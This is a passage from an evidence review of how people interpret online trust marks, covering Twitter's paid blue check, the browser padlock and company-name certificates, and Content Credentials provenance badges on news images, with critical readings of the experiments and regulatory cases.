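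At the start, 44 per cent of participants favoured the account with the check. After they were shown a policy, more than two thirds did, whichever type of policy it was. Powers and colleagues warn against crediting the policies with that rise, because by then they had also asked people to think about verification. No comparison group saw the posts a second time without a policy. The researchers see a practical danger in the rise, because an impostor might gain credibility simply by drawing attention to a check that was given without verifying identity.

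### Explaining the badge made people trust it more

Geels, Graßl and colleagues (2024) found in *Virtual lab coats* that telling people what a badge means, the obvious remedy for misreading, can encourage them to read too much into it. They ran two experiments with people in the UK. The first, in August 2021, had 525 participants. The second, in December 2022, took place four days after Twitter relaunched its paid check and had 491 participants in the final analysis.

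Participants saw one post by an unknown author. Some saw an identity badge, which meant the platform had confirmed who the author was. Others saw a credential badge, which the researchers had invented to confirm a fact about the author, such as that they worked for a hospital. A control group saw no badge. Everyone rated how credible the author and the post were, read an explanation of all the badges, and then rated the same post again.

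The table shows how much more credible people found a post with an identity badge than one without, averaged across topics. The figures are differences on the statistical model's underlying scale, with 95 per cent credible intervals in brackets.

| | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 experiment | 0.35 (−0.03 to 0.75) | 1.26 (0.85 to 1.66) |
| 2022 experiment | −0.22 (−0.73 to 0.30) | 1.17 (0.64 to 1.72) |

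Before people read an explanation of the identity badge, it had no clear overall effect in either experiment, although it made a medical tweet more believable in 2021. After they read that the badge confirmed only the author's identity, they gave it more weight as evidence for the post. This makes little sense when the author is unknown, because confirming a stranger's name tells you almost nothing about whether the stranger is right.

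The credential badge also led people to give a hospital worker extra credibility on car security, another error, which Geels and colleagues call the "virtual lab coat effect". In the 2022 experiment, some people saw a medical credential on a post about hackers attacking internet-connected cars. Before the explanation, the credential's effect on the post's credibility was unclear (0.24, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.91). Afterwards it was 1.62 (0.93 to 2.33), not far below the 2.01 for a post about preventing strokes.

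The team also tried putting the credential in a signature below the post, so that people would read the claim first. After the explanation, a medical signature made the stroke post more credible (2.00), but its effect on the car post was uncertain (0.52, from −0.22 to 1.23). This is promising but does not show that the signature solved the problem.

Geels and colleagues report that the gap after the explanation often came from *lower* ratings for posts without any badge. Once people had been told that an author could have an identity badge, a credential badge or neither, they thought less of authors with neither. That is unfair if most honest people have never had the chance to get a badge.

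One of the team's three questions about the post's credibility asked how "authentic" it was, which weakens the measure. Someone who has just learned that the author's identity is confirmed could reasonably rate the post as more authentic without thinking its claim more accurate. But answers to the three questions were closely related, so this probably does not explain the whole effect.

### Is it a matter of attention?

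Whether the researchers drew attention to the check could explain why some of them found an effect and others did not. Vaidya and colleagues measured people's reactions without pointing it out, as did Neely and Witkowski, while the largest effects in the other two papers appeared after the researchers had discussed it. Once Vaidya and colleagues had drawn attention to the check, the share of people who mentioned it in their explanations rose from 1.4 to 45.4 per cent. Some of these people may have worked out what the experiment was about and tried to be helpful.

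But noticing a check is evidently not enough to sway people. Vaidya and colleagues found that people who had noticed it were no more swayed than people who had not. In the 2022 experiment by Geels and colleagues, 73 per cent correctly recognised which version of the post they had seen, but the identity badge had no clear effect before the explanation. Powers and colleagues found a 20-point gap without mentioning the check.

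Comparison may matter as much as attention. Someone who reads a single post about soda fountains can ask whether the claim is plausible and whether they care. But when two similar accounts contradict each other, readers have little besides the check to help them choose, so it can decide which post they believe. Geels and colleagues also invited a comparison, because their explanation showed people the badges that the author could have had. This hypothesis fits all four papers, but none of the teams tested it. They would have needed to point out the badge to some people, chosen at random, with both single posts and pairs.

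Geels and colleagues explain the result differently, arguing that Vaidya and colleagues should have asked about belief rather than acting and sharing. People do share things they doubt and believe things they never share. However, Neely and Witkowski asked directly about accuracy and found no significant effect either. Geels and colleagues have a stronger objection, which is that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. By the rule in their own paper, the result from Vaidya and colleagues would count as inconclusive.

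If people use checks mainly to compare accounts, the checks matter little for most posts in a feed but a good deal when an impersonator uses the same name as the real account.

### The fake Eli Lilly account

In November 2022, a fake Eli Lilly account, @EliLillyandCo, tweeted that insulin was free. The tweet spread quickly, and patients and healthcare providers reacted with hope and confusion, according to Xiao and colleagues. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. By then, the real company's market value had fallen by billions of dollars on unusually heavy trading.

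It is unclear whether the tweet caused the fall, though people often tell the story as if it did. Geels and colleagues, for example, write that many readers believed the impostors and that the companies' shares dropped as a consequence. Xiao and colleagues are more careful, noting that the tweet's effect is hard to separate from general movements in healthcare shares and that the tweet was partly a satire on the price of insulin. Investors also had reason to sell even if they didn't believe the tweet, since a joke that draws millions of people's attention to the price of a company's product could worry shareholders who know it is a joke.

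It is also unclear how much the check contributed. The account had a convincing name too, and we can't know how many people it would have fooled without the badge. The episode does show that Twitter's $8 check did not stop someone from impersonating a large company.

The December relaunch, with its phone requirement and account reviews, did not stop impersonation. In January 2023 a Washington Post journalist got a check for a fake Senator Ed Markey account by renaming an existing account and buying a temporary phone number.

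### Who bought the checks?

To look for a wider pattern, Xiao and colleagues also collected 15 million English-language tweets from October 2022 and recorded whether the accounts that posted them had checks in early November, just before the change, and again on 10 January 2023. That left 2.85 million accounts, about 23,300 of which had newly bought a blue check. The researchers then read the recent tweets of three random samples: 157 of the new buyers, 173 accounts with legacy checks, and 149 accounts from the whole collection.

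The buyers resembled ordinary users more than they resembled legacy holders of the check. Journalists and news outlets made up 36 per cent of the legacy sample but accounted for only one of the 157 buyers. Buyers were also more likely than legacy holders to post in support of Republican politicians, and their tweets about Elon Musk were friendlier than those of ordinary users.

Accounts that heavily promoted one particular cryptocurrency or NFT (a kind of tradable digital token) were significantly more common among the buyers than in either of the other samples. Xiao and colleagues suggest that these promoters were buying checks to make their projects look legitimate, and so were profiting from the public's misreading of the badge.

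That is plausible, but the promoters may have had other motives. The subscription brought benefits besides the check, and from 5 January 2023 Twitter gave posts from accounts with checks more prominence, which would appeal to anyone with something to sell. Some promoters may have admired Musk. Promoting a cryptocurrency is also not fraud in itself, and the researchers did not try to find out whether anyone lost money.

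But their method would have missed many of the worst offenders. The collection included only accounts that had tweeted in October 2022, so it left out anyone who opened an account in November to impersonate a company. The researchers also dropped accounts that had disappeared by January, which would include impostors Twitter had caught. The figures show what kind of established account chose to pay, but they are a poor guide to how much impersonation took place.

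### The European Commission's case against X

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €45 million for the blue check, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The rest was for failings over advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to verify their users, as the Polish regulator UKE notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), but X was fined over the check because it implied that it had verified its users.

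Most of the Commission's evidence on this point concerned X's procedures and design. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, picks out several details:

- X's reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified status.
- A user who wanted to know what the check meant had to get through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page.
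- X gave subscribers' replies more prominence, and the more expensive the subscription, the greater the boost.

Besides citing the survey by Xiao and colleagues, the Commission argued that it could rely on its own evidence because the infringements were "self-explanatory".

According to the European Commission's decision, X argued that the law was unclear and came with too little guidance, that people generally knew the new meaning of "verified", that the Commission had too little evidence, and that the survey proved little. The 2023 surveys make the claim about general awareness look weak.

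X's complaint about the evidence is stronger on the question of harm. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission concluded the check increased users' exposure to scams, including impersonation fraud. The experiments make this believable when an impostor competes with a genuine account, but they do not show how often that happens, and none measured fraud.

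A critique published by Verfassungsblog (2025) goes further, arguing that scam victims are deceived by how accounts behave, so the badge is largely irrelevant, and that symbols can change meaning over time. The experiments with single posts lend some support to the first argument, but the 20-point gap between the two accounts in the experiment by Powers and colleagues counts against it. The critique also overlooks that a subscription makes a scammer's replies visible to more people, even if the check persuades nobody. Samyn and Rossetti therefore want X to change how its algorithm treats accounts with the check, as well as explain the badge more clearly.

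The case has also become a political dispute. In January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision by subpoena, published it and called it censorship. Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) describes how they drew attention to one of the decision's examples, a Donald Duck parody account with verified status. Few people would be fooled by the account, but it does illustrate the Commission's point that X gave out the status without establishing who was behind an account. The Commission itself published the decision in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

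Cook and Chan note that when the US applied to support X at the EU's General Court, it was the second time in three months that the Justice Department had stepped in to defend one of Musk's companies. A Commission spokesman said the Commission had a "solid case" and was ready to defend it.

The Commission had given X 60 working days to explain how it would stop using the check deceptively. The visible result so far is the new "Premium" wording in Europe.

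## What did the browser padlock show about technical trust marks?

The padlock in a browser's address bar is technically closer to the Content Credentials icon than Twitter's check is. Both the padlock and the icon show that software has checked a digital certificate, but not whether the certificate's holder is honest. When Google surveyed web users in 2021, they had been seeing padlocks for about two decades, but only 11 per cent identified the precise meaning. Two years later, Google removed the padlock from Chrome's address bar.

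### What the padlock and the company name certified

When a browser connects to a website over HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol, nobody on the network in between can read or alter the data they exchange. The site's certificate also confirms that the browser has reached the domain in the address bar, such as google.com. To get an ordinary "domain-validated" certificate, website owners only have to prove to a certificate authority that they control the domain. The padlock showed that the connection was encrypted and the domain confirmed. It did not show who owned the domain, and the website could still be fraudulent or hacked.

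A company could pay a higher fee and undergo days or weeks of checks to get an extended validation certificate, which ties the domain to a legal entity. Most browsers then displayed the company's legal name and country beside the padlock. This label is the nearest equivalent to the signer's name in a Content Credential. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes its weaknesses. The personal finance site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc.", which was correct but little help to anyone who did not know that Intuit owned it. One researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payments company and got a certificate in that name. Another got one for a company called "Identity Verified".

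### What people thought the padlock meant

For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues surveyed people in 2015 as they browsed normally. When a volunteer opened a suitable page, a browser extension displayed a question about what the symbol beside the address meant. Of the 733 people who answered about the green padlock, fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know, and only about 3 per cent wrote that it meant the website was trustworthy.

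These volunteers were not typical, since most had probably heard of the study through technology news and 90 per cent were men. About 36 per cent gave answers too vague to judge, because they mentioned security in general and could have meant either the connection or the whole website. Another 596 people were asked about the white page symbol that Chrome then used for unencrypted pages, and only 21 per cent of them said it meant a lack of security. Even technology enthusiasts understood the padlock much better than the symbol for an unencrypted page.

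The team then tested eight icon shapes in five colours. The padlock and the shield did about equally well as signs of a secure connection, and Google kept the padlock because people had already learned to look for it. The words beside the icon also made a difference, as 40 per cent of respondents said they would feel "not at all safe" when a warning icon appeared with "http", compared with 58 per cent when it appeared with "Not secure".

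The 11 per cent figure comes from a later survey of 1,880 American Chrome users by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*. They showed people the padlock and a list of possible meanings, and let them tick several. "The website is secure" got 74 per cent, "the connection to the website is secure" 70 per cent, and "it is safe to enter data" 51 per cent. The researchers then sorted respondents into three groups:

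- 11 per cent expected a secure connection and nothing else.
- 59 per cent expected a secure connection and something more.
- 30 per cent expected other kinds of protection, but not a secure connection.

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues conclude that 89 per cent had misconceptions, but this is a harsh reading of the answers. The 30 per cent had clearly misread the padlock. The 59 per cent knew what it certified, and some of them may have ticked "the website is secure" as a loose way of saying so. Slides by Thompson and colleagues show that earlier versions of Chrome displayed the word "Secure" beside the padlock, so Google had encouraged that wording. The checklist probably also raised the figures, as in the Twitter surveys. The survey is therefore good evidence that few people knew the padlock's limits, but weaker evidence that nine in ten held a dangerous belief about it.

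### An online shop without a padlock

Earlier in the same survey, respondents looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. A random third saw a padlock in the address bar, a third saw no icon, and a third saw the "tune" icon, a picture of sliders that many apps use for settings. The table shows how many said they would probably continue with an order. The last two columns cover only people who mentioned the padlock, or its absence, when they explained their judgement of the shop.

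| Icon | Everyone | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Same people, after seeing the security panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 94% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 21% | 78% |
| No icon | 50% | 17% | 78% |

The shop lost about a quarter of respondents when the padlock was removed, although nothing else changed. Most of them did not mention the padlock, but those who noticed it was missing were very suspicious. Their inference from absence was wrong here, because the connection was secure in all three versions.

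The panel, which opens when a user clicks the icon, showed that the connection was secure. This corrected a mistake for people who had seen no padlock. The panel gave no information about whether the shop would deliver the goods, yet willingness to order rose even among people who had already seen the padlock. As in the experiments by Geels and colleagues, a correct explanation seems to have led some people to trust the mark for more than it certified.

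Von Zezschwitz and colleagues warn that real shoppers probably think about the padlock less than people who have just been asked in a survey to judge a website. Google went ahead with the change, announcing in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that the tune icon would replace the padlock in Chrome 117 that September. The padlock moved to the menu behind the new icon, according to HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*, and Google planned to remove it entirely on iPhones, where users could not tap it.

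Google hoped that the tune icon would not suggest that a site was trustworthy and would look more clickable than the padlock. Its own survey gives only mixed evidence that the icon looked more clickable. When asked where they would click to learn more about the shop, 50 per cent of people chose the padlock and 40 per cent the tune icon. The tune icon did slightly better among people who had not mentioned the padlock (32 against 26 per cent). TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* called the replacement "much more unclear", which is fair, though an icon that people don't recognise is less likely to give them false confidence.

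### Millions of users and a missing company name

Thompson and colleagues observed what people did instead of asking them. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the company name from a random 1 per cent of users of Chrome's standard version and compared their behaviour with that of another 1 per cent who still saw it. Each group contained millions of people. The table shows how both groups behaved on websites with extended validation certificates.

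| Behaviour | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page load | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Suggested card details accepted, when offered | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Security panel opened, per page load | 0.25% | 0.02% |

This result is much firmer than a finding of "no significant difference" in a small survey. If hiding the name reduced form submissions at all, the drop was probably no more than 0.3 percentage points. The name attracted clicks on the panel, but some were probably accidental, since the name took up a lot of space and people who opened the panel seldom did anything there.

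The experiment used genuine websites, so it imitated a perfect copy of a site with only the company name missing. The team acknowledges that a missing name might still alert someone to a cruder fake, for instance by prompting them to look at a strange address. Most websites didn't display a company name either, so people had no reason to stop and think when it was missing.

Surveys by the same team suggest that people would not have read the name carefully anyway. The team showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a login page for PayPal or HSBC, sometimes with the wrong country, such as Russia or Mexico, beside the company name. The wrong country made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8 per cent in any group noticed something odd, and one of them wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." In another survey, 85 per cent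 of 1,180 people identified a fake login page as Google's although the address ended in tinyurl.com, so a certificate for a named domain would give them little protection.

In August 2019, Chrome and Firefox both announced that they would stop displaying the company name in the address bar (Hunt, *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong*). Firefox moved it to a panel (Hofmann, 2019, *Intent to Ship*). Callan (2019), in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them*, objected on behalf of Sectigo, which had a commercial interest because it sells the certificates. The field experiment did test only one design, but Thompson and colleagues note that earlier redesigns had made the name easier to notice or understand without helping people detect attacks.

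### Did two decades of padlocks teach people nothing?

By 2021, most people clearly had a general idea of what the browser padlock meant, but they had not learned the limits of what it guaranteed. In a 2002 study that Felt and colleagues review, about half of those interviewed could recognise a secure connection from screenshots. In Google's later survey, 70 per cent knew that the padlock had to do with a secure connection. The two questions were too different for the results to measure progress.

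Experience probably does little to correct this. Most shops are honest, so people who trust a shop because of its padlock usually receive their goods and feel they were right to trust it. Many people had also learned the broad meaning from official-sounding advice to "look for the lock". Krebs on Security (2018) reports that most internet users had taken this advice to heart, and cites a survey by the anti-phishing company PhishLabs in which more than 80 per cent thought the green padlock meant that a site was legitimate, safe or both.

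The padlock's history therefore doesn't show the effect of exposure alone, because people were also given bad advice. Redesigning the icon didn't solve the problem either. In a 2023 statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google said it had redesigned the icon in 2016 because so many people misunderstood it, but found in 2021 that only 11 per cent of those asked understood it correctly. Google gave no comparable figure from before the redesign, so the change may have helped a little. Still, the makers of provenance badges have no good reason to expect that people will learn a badge's limits just by seeing it often.

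### How phishing sites got the padlock

In the third quarter of 2017, 25 per cent of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, had a padlock. A year later the figure was 49 per cent, according to Krebs on Security. APWG's *Phishing Attacks Double in 2020 and October Shatters All-Time Monthly Records* reports that it reached 84 per cent at the end of 2020. By 2023, nearly all phishing sites had a padlock, according to Google.

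Criminals could get genuine certificates for phishing sites, because anyone who registers a domain that looks like PayPal's controls that domain and so qualifies for a domain-validated certificate. PhishLabs' *More than half of phishing sites use HTTPS* attributes the rise to free certificates and to the general spread of encryption, which browsers had encouraged by warning users about sites without it. *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2021) adds that weaknesses in how certificate authorities work may have contributed.

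There is some evidence that the padlock helped phishers. In *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy* (2019), Ma, Reynolds and colleagues sent simulated phishing attacks to 266 people, and more of them clicked or entered passwords when they saw signs of HTTPS. The researchers call their study only "suggestive".

The rule of probability for missing AI labels also works for a padlock that is present:

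odds that a site is honest after seeing a padlock = odds before × (share of honest sites with a padlock ÷ share of phishing sites with one)

More than half of page loads already used HTTPS in 2016, and in late 2017 a quarter of phishing sites had a padlock. Seeing a padlock therefore roughly doubled the odds that a site was honest. "Look for the lock" was then a fairly useful rule, because most criminals had not obtained a certificate. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95 to 99 per cent of page loads used HTTPS by about 2020. With 95 per cent of honest pages and 84 per cent of phishing sites carrying the padlock, it multiplied the odds by only 1.13, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of honesty to 53 per cent.

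These figures are rough because page loads count popular websites many times. Counting each website once, APWG put the share with encryption at 66.8 per cent, which would make the padlock more common on phishing sites than on websites in general.

A mark can be useful even when nearly everyone has it. If every honest site had a padlock and no phishing site could get one, the padlock would be a perfect guide. It lost its value because dishonest people could get it as easily as honest ones. As more honest sites adopted it, its absence became more informative. On the same figures, a missing padlock would have cut the chance that a site was honest from 50 per cent to about 24 per cent.

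Browsers could therefore stop marking encrypted connections and instead warn users about unencrypted ones. Thompson and colleagues compared this in their slides to a car dashboard, which has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public website. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that users can miss a passive "Not Secure" badge, and that it appears only after they have taken the risk. When Google tried out the warnings, the typical user saw fewer than one a week.

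### Where the comparison fails

Every padlock had the same meaning, so people who learned it once could apply it everywhere, but the Content Credentials icon appears on both photographs and synthetic pictures. If cameras and AI generators all signed their files, viewers could not tell from the icon alone whether a picture was real, but the panels would be more useful than they are now.

The padlock studies suggest that few users open an information panel unprompted. Half of the respondents in Google's survey clicked the padlock when researchers asked them to look for more information about a shop. In the field experiment, 4.65 per cent of users who could see company names opened the panel at least once, compared with 0.45 per cent of those who could not see the names. A surprising news photograph may make people more curious than a routine visit to a bank's website, but designers should not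 assume that most viewers will open the panel.

Warnings about a missing record are also much harder to justify for pictures than for websites. Public websites can get a certificate for free, and nearly all of them had one before Chrome started asking permission. Google left private network addresses out of the default warnings, partly because their owners cannot easily get certificates. Most real photographs are in a similar position, because the camera did not support C2PA or a platform stripped the record. If 2 per cent of real photographs reached viewers with a camera's signed record, and no fakes did, a missing record would multiply the odds that a picture is fake by only 1.02. A warning on every unsigned picture would then appear on 98 per cent of the real ones.

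Browser makers also had the advantage of putting the padlock in the address bar, where websites could not draw, but this did not always help. Felt and colleagues describe an earlier study in which several people thought a padlock inside the web page mattered more than the browser's own. A provenance badge often sits on top of the picture, where a forger can easily add a copy.

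## What do people conclude from Content Credentials on news images?

Content Credentials can help people spot a doctored picture, but they can also make people doubt a genuine one if its provenance record is incomplete. In the largest experiment so far, they also raised trust in news outlets by up to half a point on a seven-point scale. It is unclear whether that extra trust is a mistake, because the credentials describe the picture, not the outlet that published it.

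### True and false posts in a mock feed

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the US and UK a copy of a Twitter feed with nine posts, each with an image or video. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each image or video and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then looked at a short guide to provenance badges and rated the same posts again, this time with badges that opened a panel showing the history of each image or video.

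Most of the posts came from the archives of the fact-checking site Snopes. The researchers based the histories on Snopes's findings and invented plausible signers. C2PA funded the work, and the team included employees of Adobe and the BBC, so the researchers had no obvious reason to make provenance badges look bad.

Each participant saw two fakes made by combining material from different sources. One was a video of a dog narrowly escaping an alligator pit. The other was a picture of Eric Trump holding a shovel backwards (for Americans) or of a dog defecating on the steps of 10 Downing Street (for Britons). The panel showed the originals used in each fake. After the badges appeared, average agreement that the content was real fell from 3.1 to 2.2 for the video and from 2.6 to 1.8 for the picture. This is a clear benefit, but a real forger would be unlikely to leave a record of the originals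 on the file.

The results for honest posts were less encouraging. About half the participants saw only normal records. The rest saw a mix of normal, "incomplete" and "invalid" records. "Incomplete" meant that someone had edited the picture in a program that did not support C2PA, and "invalid" meant that someone had tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain these terms to participants. The table shows how ratings of honest posts changed once the badges appeared.

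| Record on the honest post | Trust in the picture | Agreement with the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with only normal records | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Normal, in a mixed feed | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

The changes in the first row could be chance. The last two rows each cover a single news post, the first with an artist's picture of immune cells and the second with a photograph of trucks on an empty street in Myanmar. Judging by the ratings of people with normal feeds, who saw the same two posts with normal records, the posts themselves explain little of the drop. Compared with that group, trust changed 0.48 points less favourably among people who saw the incomplete version of the immune cell post, and 1.13 points less favourably among those who saw the invalid version of the Myanmar post.

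An incomplete record is a weak reason to distrust a picture, since the photographer may just have cropped it in older software. An invalid record is a better reason, because people who tamper with records may have something to hide. But nobody had altered the Arizona pilot image that stopped validating after a year, and a reader who saw a red warning on it would have had no way of knowing that.

Participants' comments suggest that some misread the badge as a judgment of the picture. One liked the colour change because it indicated "there could be a problem with the image", although it actually indicated a problem with the record. Another wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". Participants rated their own understanding of the badges at 4.1 out of 5 on average, yet in their comments they commonly asked for a clearer explanation of terms such as "invalid"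 and "incomplete".

The same posts with the same normal badge also gained slightly more trust, about 0.08 points, in feeds that included some faulty records than in feeds where every record was normal. Gaps in other people's records can apparently make a picture look more reliable.

### The meteor and the volcano

One post in this experiment paired a genuine photograph with a false claim, which makes it a good test of overextension. The camera angle made a meteor seem to fall into a volcano, though it probably came down about 10 kilometres away. Nobody had doctored the photograph, so its provenance record was normal.

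Feng and colleagues do not report the result for this post separately, but their averages give a good idea of it. In the mixed feeds, the meteor photograph and the alligator video were the only false posts with normal records, and agreement with their claims fell by an average of 0.25 points. Across all feeds, agreement with the claim about the video fell by 0.92 points. If it fell by the same amount in the mixed feeds, the change for the meteor photograph (*x*) follows:

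(−0.92 + *x*) ÷ 2 = −0.25, so *x* = +0.42

Another calculation from the team's averages gives a rise of about 0.2. On either estimate, people seem to have been more willing to believe the false claim after seeing that the photograph had a clean provenance record.

The wording of the claim may explain part of the rise. It described the post as "a real photo" of a meteor falling into a volcano, and the photo was indeed real. Some participants may have agreed more strongly because they had learned this, without changing their minds about where the meteor landed. The result also comes from only one post, so it suggests a possible problem but is weak evidence of its size.

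### More detail, more trust

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in October and November 2024. YouGov recruited 6,114 adults in Norway, the UK and the US. Each person saw previews of three articles from an outlet with high public trust in their country and three from one with low trust, such as BBC News and The Sun in the UK. The articles were mainly about finance and economics, which the researchers chose as fairly neutral subjects.

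Under the pictures, participants saw one of four things:

- no credentials
- the Content Credentials logo with the name of the information provider
- source details, such as the photographer, date and location
- a full panel, which added how the picture had been verified and how it had been edited.

The table compares the last three with no credentials. All of the figures are points on a seven-point scale.

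| Shown under the picture | The image's background is clear | The outlet's images are fair, accurate and unbiased | The outlet is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source details | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

The full panel raised average trust in the outlets from about 3.9 without credentials to about 4.4. In the US, the logo alone made no difference to trust. The researchers found no sign that the effect on trust depended on people's age, gender, politics or general trust in the media.

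Low-trust outlets gained about 0.05 points more than high-trust ones for each step up in detail, or about 0.16 points more with the full panel. That advantage is small beside the gap of roughly one point between low-trust outlets such as The Sun and high-trust outlets such as the BBC. The evidence for any advantage is also fairly weak (p = 0.037).

The large rise in the first column was almost inevitable, because the questions included whether it was clear who had created the image and when, and the fuller panels gave the answers. These questions measured whether people could find the information, and no part of the experiment tested whether they knew what Content Credentials certify.

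The researchers took most of the details in the credentials from the outlets and picture agencies, but made up some that were missing and used the same placeholder text to describe the edits. That is acceptable in an experiment about people's reactions, but participants rewarded outlets for some details that nobody had recorded, and they had no way to tell. A real C2PA signature would not have protected them from invented details either.

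Trattner and colleagues argue that the credentials made the images more credible, which made people trust the outlet. In their analysis, the effect on trust disappeared once they accounted for the images' credibility. However, they asked about the images in the outlet's economic coverage in general, and did so in the same part of the survey as they asked about trust in the outlet. Someone who had come to like the outlet for any reason might have given higher answers to both, so it is not clear which opinion changed first.

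The experiment doesn't show that Content Credentials help people "determine the trustworthiness of an image", although Adobe Research (2026), part of the company that founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, cites it after making that claim. All of the pictures were ordinary stock or editorial images, and the researchers deliberately left out AI-generated ones. To support the claim, an experiment would have to include pictures that deserve less trust and show that people trusted them less. The mock feed did include such pictures, and its badges lowered trust in the fakes but also in some of the honest posts.

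### Two very different results from the BBC

In 2021, the BBC began researching how to show provenance to its audience. *Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, reports that provenance information had a "primarily neutral" effect on trust, with some signs of an increase. According to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, BBC researchers told a conference that trust rose significantly among people who did not use the BBC, but not among its users, who already trusted it. Neither account gives the size of the effect or the number of people in the trust tests.

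In the larger experiment, Trattner and colleagues found that credentials improved opinions of an outlet's images slightly more among people who already used the outlet than among those who didn't. This gives little support to the idea that credentials mainly persuade people who are new to an outlet.

The BBC's tests also found that, without provenance information, people trusted pictures from members of the public most, then stock images, and the BBC's editorial images least. With provenance information, they trusted all three about equally. The information may have corrected a prejudice against professional photographs, since Bevan and colleagues note that pictures from the public are the most likely to come from an unverified source.

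A trial on the BBC News website, which began in March 2024, produced a far more favourable result. Trattner and colleagues cite a BBC report that the credentials increased trust for 83 per cent of participants and that 96 per cent found them useful. But the BBC collected its feedback from readers who had interacted with the credentials, which left out people who never noticed the panel or saw it and did not care. The trial also had no comparison group and relied on readers' own judgement of whether their trust had changed. The 83 per cent is therefore good evidence that interested readers liked the feature, but the neutral result is a better guide to its effect on everyone else.

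The BBC's panel also included more than the usual record from a camera. BBC Verify, a team of journalists who check pictures and videos, explained in it how they had established that the material was authentic, and the BBC signed their explanation, so a reader who took the panel to mean "the BBC has checked this" was right.

The checks could still be wrong. In a correction to *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*, BBC News admitted that a video of an incident at a cemetery in Haiti contained misleading gunfire. A social media user had added some of the sound from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted that passage and revised its commentary. The signature could not have revealed the mistake, but the BBC corrected it publicly, which might reasonably earn an outlet more trust.

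### What do people think the badge means?

Hardly anyone has studied what people conclude from Content Credentials on news images. Forstner, Lysova and colleagues (2025) did an experiment on this with 202 people in the UK and US, reported in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*. Their figure appears to be the only one published for badges of this kind on news pictures. In January 2026, Young and colleagues were still calling for research into how people understand provenance displays and how they respond when only some pictures have a record.

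Participants browsed a mock news site with invented newspaper names. One group saw no badges and another saw a simple C2PA badge. Two more groups saw an "Image Trust Score", one in colour and the other in black and white, modelled on the Nutri-Score grades on food packets. The score graded the quality of a picture's provenance information from A to E, but the experiment showed only A grades.

Afterwards, 44 per cent of those who had seen a badge said it showed how trustworthy the *article* was. People could choose several meanings, so some probably knew it also had to do with the picture. The figure combines all three badges, and C2PA shouldn't be blamed for all of it, because a badge with a large A for trust makes this misreading easy.

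In another respect, 44 per cent is probably too low. The researchers also counted "how trustworthy the image is" and "how much of the picture is real/fake" as correct answers. Under C2PA's guidance for designers, the icon indicates only that a picture has Content Credentials and whether they have passed validation. Someone who thinks the badge measures how much of a picture is real has misread it, but the researchers would have counted that answer as correct.

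People said they understood the Image Trust Score better than the C2PA badge, which they rated about 4 out of 7. The score is easier to understand because it gives a verdict, but that doesn't make it a better badge, since provenance information often can't support a verdict. Only 2 to 6 per cent of people clicked for an explanation of any of the badges.

All three badges significantly increased trust in the articles that people chose, but none significantly increased trust in the pictures. The average rating of the pictures was 4.81 without a badge and 4.93 with the C2PA one. Forstner and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a credible picture makes the article seem credible too. This is an odd explanation, because the badges had no clear effect on the pictures' credibility. A simpler explanation, given the 44 per cent, is that many people thought the badge was a rating of the article.

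How the questions were asked may also have contributed. Participants said whether they trusted the chosen article most out of four, but rated its picture on its own. Only two of the four articles had a badge. As with Twitter's checks, a badge may matter more when people compare sources than when they judge one item alone.

### Is the extra trust a mistake?

Readers may be right to treat an outlet's openness as a sign of reliability, even if they never check the details. Naming the photographer, date and place makes errors and deception easier for others to detect, so careless or dishonest outlets have more to lose by doing it. Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, took this view when the trial began, arguing that audiences trust the BBC's journalism more when they know how it gets its information. The results from Trattner and colleagues are consistent with this view, because trust rose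 with the amount of information and not just with the presence of a logo.

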